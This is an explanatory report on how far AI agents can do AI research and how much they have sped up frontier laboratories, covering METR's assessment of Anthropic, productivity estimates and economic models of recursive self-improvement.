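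Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, and the study didn't test what a human researcher could do in six days. But lack of time doesn't seem to explain the papers' weaknesses, because the graders complained mainly about the choice of data and the reasoning, and Opus left much of its budget unused. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they have released the reviews and some of the logs, which the team spent over a hundred hours analysing.

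Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and Intology's Zochi, with some human help, produced a paper that a major natural language processing conference accepted. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

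### Why the score matters so much

AIDE² and a side experiment by Kirgis and colleagues involved almost the same task, improving a research agent's harness. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of what had gone wrong and asked it to fix the harness. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Anthropic limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research and AIDE² had 100 rounds. But AIDE² also had a program that measured whether each change had helped, and Fable 5 did not.

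With such a program, an agent doesn't need good judgement. About 90 percent of the changes proposed in AIDE² were useless or worse, but it still made progress because scoring eliminated them. An agent that has to evaluate its own ideas needs more of them to be good, particularly if it also tends to reject good ones after a small test. Scoring must also be fast. In four hours, an agent can test 240 ideas if each test takes a minute, but it can't finish even one test that takes 12 hours.

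Agents don't always make large gains on tasks that can be scored quickly. In the nanoGPT speedrun, they had thousands of attempts but gained only a percent or two, because people had already found most of the easy improvements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. Such code is usually easy to test, so the lower success rate must have a cause other than the lack of a score.

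This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the agents got their research skills from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. They have practised improving a measurable result many times, but have probably practised deciding which result is worth pursuing far less. The pattern also means that these systems still depend on people, even when they run for days without help. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that people decide which part of the code an AI system should improve.

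A reliable automatic judge of research would change this, because developers could use its verdicts as a reward. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues kept rejecting the two papers that experts also rejected, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators along with the agents they score. This could prevent agents from outgrowing a fixed test, but it makes progress harder to verify, because a higher score might only mean that the evaluator has become more lenient.

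Models newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have better judgement. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

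## How much AI speeds up the laboratories that build it

An AI system that can't run a research project by itself can still speed up the people who run one. The researchers decide which ideas deserve more work, and the system writes the code. AI may therefore have made whole laboratories faster, even though unsupervised agents write poor papers.

### From more code to better models

Anthropic says that Claude writes about 80 percent of the company's code. For this to speed up model development, the code has to let each person get more done, that extra work has to lead to more research, and the research has to produce better models sooner. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

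Someone usually has to check code written by AI. LinearB, a software tools company, analysed 2.7 million proposed code changes from 253 organisations. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* ("AI writes code faster than people can check it"), changes by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best-performing organisations, 79 percent of agents' changes were added to the software within 30 days, compared with 92 percent of people's. In weaker organisations, the figure for agents' changes was only 37 percent. Slow review doesn't cancel the gain, since developers who used AI on at least three quarters of their coding days got 96 percent more changes accepted per week than a year earlier. But LinearB sells a product for this problem, and frequent AI users may differ from other developers in other ways.

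Programming is also only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends as much time on coding as on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, in every project. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects.

A team with twice as many ideas and the same number of processors can't test them all, so some of the extra research has to wait for computing time before it can lead to progress. Some research also isn't meant to make models more capable. At OpenAI, safety and alignment had the largest absolute increase in documented research effort of any major area in 2026, with 77 percent more working weeks in September than in January.

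### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research this implies. He stresses that the assumptions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree with them.

His simplest model is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

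Y = q_code^β × q_other^(1−β)

*Y* is a researcher's output, q_code and q_other are the amounts of code and other work, and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If the other work stays the same and the amount of code rises by a factor *M*, output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

With *M* at 8 and β at 0.5, each researcher produces √8, or 2.83, times as much.

The formula assumes a particular degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which a number σ sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other. For each value of σ, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming they divide their time as productively as possible.

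| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is of little use without other work (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less time coding, so an eightfold increase means that each hour of coding has become far more productive and has freed a lot of time. If code easily replaces other work (σ = 3), researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up can explain the eightfold increase.

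The answer depends far more on β, which Kwa fixed at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. The simple formula gives 1.9 times the output when β is 0.3 and 4.3 times when β is 0.7. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, and got 2.33 to 2.66.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who had tasks both with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use it, with a 95 percent interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code gives only 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than a factor of two. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI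 was writing most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times the old level in the next two quarters.

Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for one sanity check. In an August 2025 study of Anthropic staff, 27 percent of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. Some of those tasks were surely worthwhile, but they can't all have been as valuable as the work people did without AI.

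The weakest point of the argument is that it treats the amount of code researchers write as evidence that the code is worth writing. If they write some of it because it has become easy or fun, the model overstates their output, and we can't tell this from the number of lines. Kwa acknowledges the problem but still considers a factor of about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

A researcher who produces 2.5 times as much doesn't make the laboratory 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt:

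pace of research = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

The table follows the eightfold increase through the simple formula and then through this rule, with computing power held constant.

| | All code counts equally | Corrected for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.83 times | 2.09 times |
| Pace of the laboratory's research | 1.77 times | 1.50 times |

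Eight times as much code might make research only 50 to 80 percent faster. That would still be a very large effect, and it is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the pace would require each researcher to produce about 3.5 times as much.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers surveyed in August 2025 said they could fully hand over at most 20 percent of their work to Claude. In March 2026, the median employee in a company survey claimed to produce four times as much with AI. By October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they produced about 12 times as much on average. According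 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

If everyone at Anthropic really produced 12 times as much, the company's research would go almost four times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. METR, which had access to far better data, would have been surprised by a speedup much above threefold. It called the polls very weak evidence, because employees answer them with little thought and because a speedup in one person's work doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company.

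METR's 2025 trial supports this scepticism. Experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew, with tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20 percent slowdown with AI, based on data from February to June 2025. Even after doing the work, the developers thought that AI had sped them up by about 20 percent.

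That trial is weak evidence about the speed of developers in late 2026, who have much better tools and more practice with them. It does show how badly people can judge their own speed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that its data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also changed who took part, and the time spent on a task was hard to measure when a developer ran several agents at once.

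Developers also chose which tasks to submit. One told METR they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, because they might be randomly assigned to work without AI. If such tasks are left out, the trial measures only the tasks on which AI helps least. The second trial would probably have underestimated the speed-up for this reason, a different problem from the inflated self-reports that the first trial had exposed. METR therefore redesigned its approach and is also considering other ways to measure productivity.

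Surveys of AI companies have further problems. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the sample size, wording and coarse answer options of a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

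OpenAI more usefully asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power and, to a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Under Greenblatt's rule, a team that loses 30 percent of its computing power needs a speed-up of about 1.17 to break even, and one that loses 40 percent of its staff needs about 1.32. The rule is rough and the trade was hypothetical, but these researchers evidently don't value their agents as much as they would if the agents made them work 12 times as fast.

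OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily. In October the median researcher's agents consumed $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay, 62 percent more than in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was at least $23,000. These figures measure the computing that goes into research, not how much research gets done.

### How much of the work AI does

Both companies also try to measure how much of the research AI does by itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by the end of that year. Todd extrapolates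 from a short period of very rapid growth, and the remaining work may be harder to automate than the first 26 percent.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 percent refers to working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else went on as before, the whole would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. For a larger speed-up, Claude would have to help people with the work they still lead. The share can also rise without any speed-up if Claude leads many minor projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

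OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Its November update shows how important that direction is. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight hours. With success rates this low, agents working alone presumably fail at most tasks that take days. The label may be fair, since an intern also needs supervision, but supervising the system still takes people's time.

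In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam read the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. The figures in the November update show a clear rise, though they are OpenAI's own estimates and may come from different tasks. Naam's reading is still a reminder that models can improve rapidly on public benchmarks without improving as much at a company's actual research.

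### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic works in the opposite direction, from the pace at which the models improve back to the cause. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

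The assessors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, amounts of code, spending on agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

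The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

### How to estimate a change of slope

A simple way to get such a figure is to plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen time *T*:

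before *T*: C(t) = C_T + s(t − T)

after *T*: C(t) = C_T + a × s(t − T)

C(t) is the score at time *t*, C_T is the score at the meeting point, *s* is the earlier slope in points a year, and *a* is the acceleration. dprkay (2026) reanalyzes METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and gives the recent slope as 29 points a year. An acceleration of 1.9 would put the earlier slope at about 15.

Since *a* is a ratio, it depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45. METR acknowledges that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal.

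The confidence interval covers uncertainty within only one way of analysing the data. When METR analyses the benchmarks in other ways, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It also suggests that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the two estimates imply very different speedups at Anthropic.

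The data may also contain a jump, either instead of a steeper slope or as well as one. One unusually successful model can raise every later score without making later progress any faster. dprkay found that the scores fit a jump at Claude Mythos together with a new slope 1.63 times the old one. This is hard to distinguish from METR's result. If the old slope was 15 points a year, a new slope of 29 would add 29 points in the first year, and so would a jump of 4.5 points followed by a slope of 24.5. In the second year, the slope of 29 would add another 29 points, while the slope after the jump would add only 24.5.

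The case for a steeper slope depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

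A second METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looks at public models and finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly but becoming harder to measure. This difficulty makes any estimate of acceleration less reliable, because the estimate depends on the quality of the tests.

The AECI also covers mostly tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's own warning that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" work. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be graded this way, so if Anthropic put more effort into training on them, the index would rise faster even if the models' judgement about research improved no faster than before.

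### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If Anthropic now makes 1.9 years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in one year, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 years, and would by itself have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same share to the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers gives a factor of about 1.3 from AI.

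The factor of 1.7 falls within the range of 1.5 to 1.8 implied by Kwa's argument and Greenblatt's rule, while 1.3 is below it. This rough agreement is some evidence that the effect is real. But the methods aren't fully independent, since METR also considered Anthropic's code output and staff surveys. None of them tested the effect of taking AI tools away from some teams.

METR reached its figure mainly by ruling out other causes and asking whether AI could plausibly explain the rest. It is confident that training compute is not the reason. Anthropic's computing power has grown throughout, but steady growth had already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. Compute could explain the faster pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that growth in training compute had not.

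Other causes are harder to exclude. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, points out that a company's methods, data and organisation can change at the same time as its use of AI. Anthropic could also have moved computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing its total computing power any faster. METR could consider this because it saw how much computing power went into different kinds of training, but outsiders can't repeat the check. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so the 80 percent applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year.

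In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people rather than by contributing entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon become more important. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model without help. This fits the experiments in which agents did the engineering well but chose badly among ideas.

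This is compatible with the RL explanation, since AI may have helped Anthropic's researchers prepare the RL that improved the models. The assessment is the best public evidence that AI has sped up recent progress, but it doesn't show which training methods the faster research went into.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they did, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

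The AECI figures are public but uncertain, and most of the evidence that persuaded METR is secret. thezvi takes this as a sign that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the secret evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. Members of the METR team also disagreed somewhat with each other.

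The result seems to have surprised METR. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's judgement is more persuasive than if it had found what it expected, but it is not a substitute for the data.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. Its August 2026 risk report acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which also read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative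 to the public than "less than 2".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of its pace as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, wrote that Anthropic now appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

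With a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below 2. A company that must act when its pace doubles can therefore keep reporting "not yet" for a long time without saying anything false. A rule that applied once the interval included 2 would take effect earlier, but sometimes before the pace had doubled.

McCandlish responded on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also promised that Anthropic would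 publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands relative to the thresholds in its policy.

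## When faster research would keep accelerating by itself

METR estimates that AI has roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, but another doubling won't necessarily follow. Better models make research faster, but the improvements that remain are usually harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed to find the next one.

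Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to develop a generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of the laboratory's research. If the next generation takes 1.5 times as much work, development speeds up to 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, but if it takes 2.5 times as much work, development slows to 15 months.

| Work for each generation, compared with the last | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
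|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

AI is still very useful in the bottom row, since the second generation would take 30 months without it, but each generation takes longer than the last. In the top row, the total time never exceeds 48 months, no matter how many generations there are, so something outside the example would have to stop the process. All three rows begin with the same doubling of research speed, so someone who had seen only that doubling couldn't tell which row they were in.

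### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this race into an economic model. They ask when AI progress would speed up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. The basic version has five variables:

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute.
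- Ȧ is the rate at which *A* improves.
- *C* is the capability of the models.
- *L* is human research labour.
- *T* is training compute.

Efficiency (*A*) and training compute determine capability, and people and models together improve efficiency. A gain in efficiency therefore changes how hard the next improvement is to find and also produces more capable models that help to find it.

The model measures each effect by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If e(X→Y) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X, progress in efficiency is self-sustaining when

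e(A→Ȧ) + e(A→C) × e(C→Ȧ) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is Ȧ/A. If *A* rises by 1 percent and Ȧ rises by more than 1 percent, the growth rate goes up.

Suppose the first elasticity is 0.4, the second 0.5 and the third 0.8. The total feedback is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is twice what it would be without AI assistance but still below 1, so growth slows down. If models become more useful for research and the third elasticity rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first elasticity is well below 1, so AI assistance would have to make up the difference.

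Elasticities can also change, so acceleration may start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that only narrow abilities would accelerate, such as optimising algorithms and other work that is easy to check, while the abilities that matter to most of the economy improve more slowly.

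### The estimates

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI agents into a single quantity, research effort (*R*). The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

(return to research) × e(C→R) × e(A→C) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. For the last term, the researchers estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3) to the Epoch Capabilities Index. This assumes that tripling efficiency through better algorithms raises the index as much as tripling training compute.

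Nobody has measured the middle term well, so the researchers calculate how large it would have to be. Historically, companies tripled their research effort each year to triple efficiency, and tripling efficiency adds 7 index points. For AI to take over that growth in effort, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to add about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

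Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is equivalent to 9 percent per point compounded over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough for research to keep accelerating by itself, but was strengthening.

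An average can hide that strengthening. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a 19 percent gain, which is above the threshold. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft.

The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate cited in the paper suggests, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain. But tenfold growth fits badly with the other inputs. Combined with the paper's figure of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies that the index should rise by about 25 points a year. The index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is close to what a yearly tripling of efficiency implies.

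### What METR's later findings change

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a higher figure for staff productivity, a 12-fold gain that staff reported in October. Over 16 index points, that gain would be almost exactly enough for research to keep accelerating by itself. But the internal model staff were using is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain spans more than 16 points, and the average gain per point falls somewhat short even if the polls are accurate.

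The recent trend in those polls doesn't settle the question either. The reported gain had doubled within "a few months". If Anthropic's models were improving by 29 points a year, as in dprkay's analysis, the gain grew by about 15 percent per point if it doubled in two months, and by about 7 percent per point if it doubled in four. A worker's productivity also isn't the same as research effort, which includes computing power.

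Other inputs have changed too. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23 percent. However, METR found no speed-up in the growth of training compute that would explain Anthropic's faster progress, so efficiency has probably been growing faster, which would raise the return and lower the threshold.

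METR saw several of the model's inputs, which according to thezvi included historical data on algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders can't use them to redo the calculation because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's findings therefore strengthen the case that AI feeds back into AI progress, but they don't show that the feedback has passed the threshold.

### Computing power for experiments

A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of them. But the same chips would also have to run the experiments.

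Faster research is more likely to keep accelerating by itself if experiments don't have to grow along with the models. If a useful test takes 1 percent of the computing power of a full training run, and full runs become ten times larger, each test also needs ten times as much computing power. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can then run only a tenth as many tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far research labour can replace experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if tests must grow in proportion. The constraint is much weaker if small tests can predict large runs well enough, but nobody yet knows whether they can.

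Some algorithms also work better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in pretraining algorithms was 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Progress might therefore slow if training runs stopped growing. But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their computing budgets were growing, and with a fixed budget they might look for different methods.

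Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing power has already contributed more to the speed-up than METR's 80 percent figure for AI's share suggests. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. AI would then account for 46 percent of the speed-up, and Tadepalli also puts its share below half. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is different from research compute.

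More chips can relieve this bottleneck, and better models bring in revenue to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate economic loop. It can also accelerate progress, but more slowly than software improvements can, because factories and data centres take years to build.

### Research judgement and slow evaluation

Agents' poor judgement could slow the loop even with plenty of computing power. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled the engineering well but chose badly among ideas. If people still have to make those choices, their time limits how much research the agents can usefully do.

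There are some signs that models are getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is probably easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic tested its own model.

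Good judgement is more valuable when evaluation is slow. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that pretraining is hard for agents to improve because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Prompts and harnesses are easier to improve, since an agent can try many versions cheaply and keep the best.

Some waiting remains even if every decision is good. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Suppose three of the 12 months in the opening example are a training run that AI can't shorten. Each generation would then take at least three months, however fast the remaining research became, so the pace could rise at most fourfold. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model through repeated post-training, or by making training more efficient. It is unclear how far either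 approach can go.

### The supply of human-written tasks and tests

Reinforcement learning ties progress more directly to human work. If coding gains depend on environments that experts write, and each generation of models needs new ones because it has mastered the old ones, faster AI research doesn't make the next generation arrive much sooner.

Suppose a new model needs 10,000 expert-written tasks, and the available experts can write 1,000 a month. Writing them would take 10 months even if agents finished the rest of the research in a week. If the next model needs 15,000 tasks, writing them would take 15 months. The laboratory could hire more experts, but then the acceleration would depend on a growing human workforce and would not be self-sustaining.

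This tie may be stronger than the basic model suggests. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, part of the yearly tripling in efficiency came from better data that people selected or wrote, and that part would not continue automatically with a fixed human workforce.

METR saw no evidence that data, algorithms or computing power would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Progress may still depend on human work, because a company can avoid a shortage of training tasks by paying more people to write them.

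AI can make the supply of tasks less dependent on expert time by drafting tasks for people to review. If this cuts the expert time per task from 20 hours to 2, the same experts can supply ten times as many. But the gain happens only once unless later models cut the time again. With a fixed number of experts, human time per task has to fall at least as fast as the number of tasks needed rises, just to keep the supply from slowing development.

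Removing the tie to human work entirely would require tasks that models can create and a grader that stays reliable without new human judgements. Parts of AI research come close to meeting these conditions. An agent that changes a training program can run it and measure whether the model learns faster, and it can test thousands of different changes the same way. Chan and colleagues consider this an advantage over fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slower and more expensive. But researchers have no comparable test for whether an idea is worth a year's work.

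Broad transfer would also help. If practice on measurable research taught models good judgement about research that can't be measured, people would not need to write tests for every research skill. Transfer experiments so far support this for habits such as checking one's work, but not for choosing research questions.

To test whether AI is improving the supply of training tasks as well as using it, a laboratory could have two successive models build training environments with the same computing budget and the same hours of human review, then train identical copies of a third model, one on each set. The answer would be yes if the newer model's environments consistently produced larger gains on independent tests.

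### Where the experts disagree

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model speeds up the development of its successor, developers have less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts work on the next. This is a reason to prepare even if the acceleration later fades.

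Chan and colleagues argue that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their main quantitative evidence is estimates of the return to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months.

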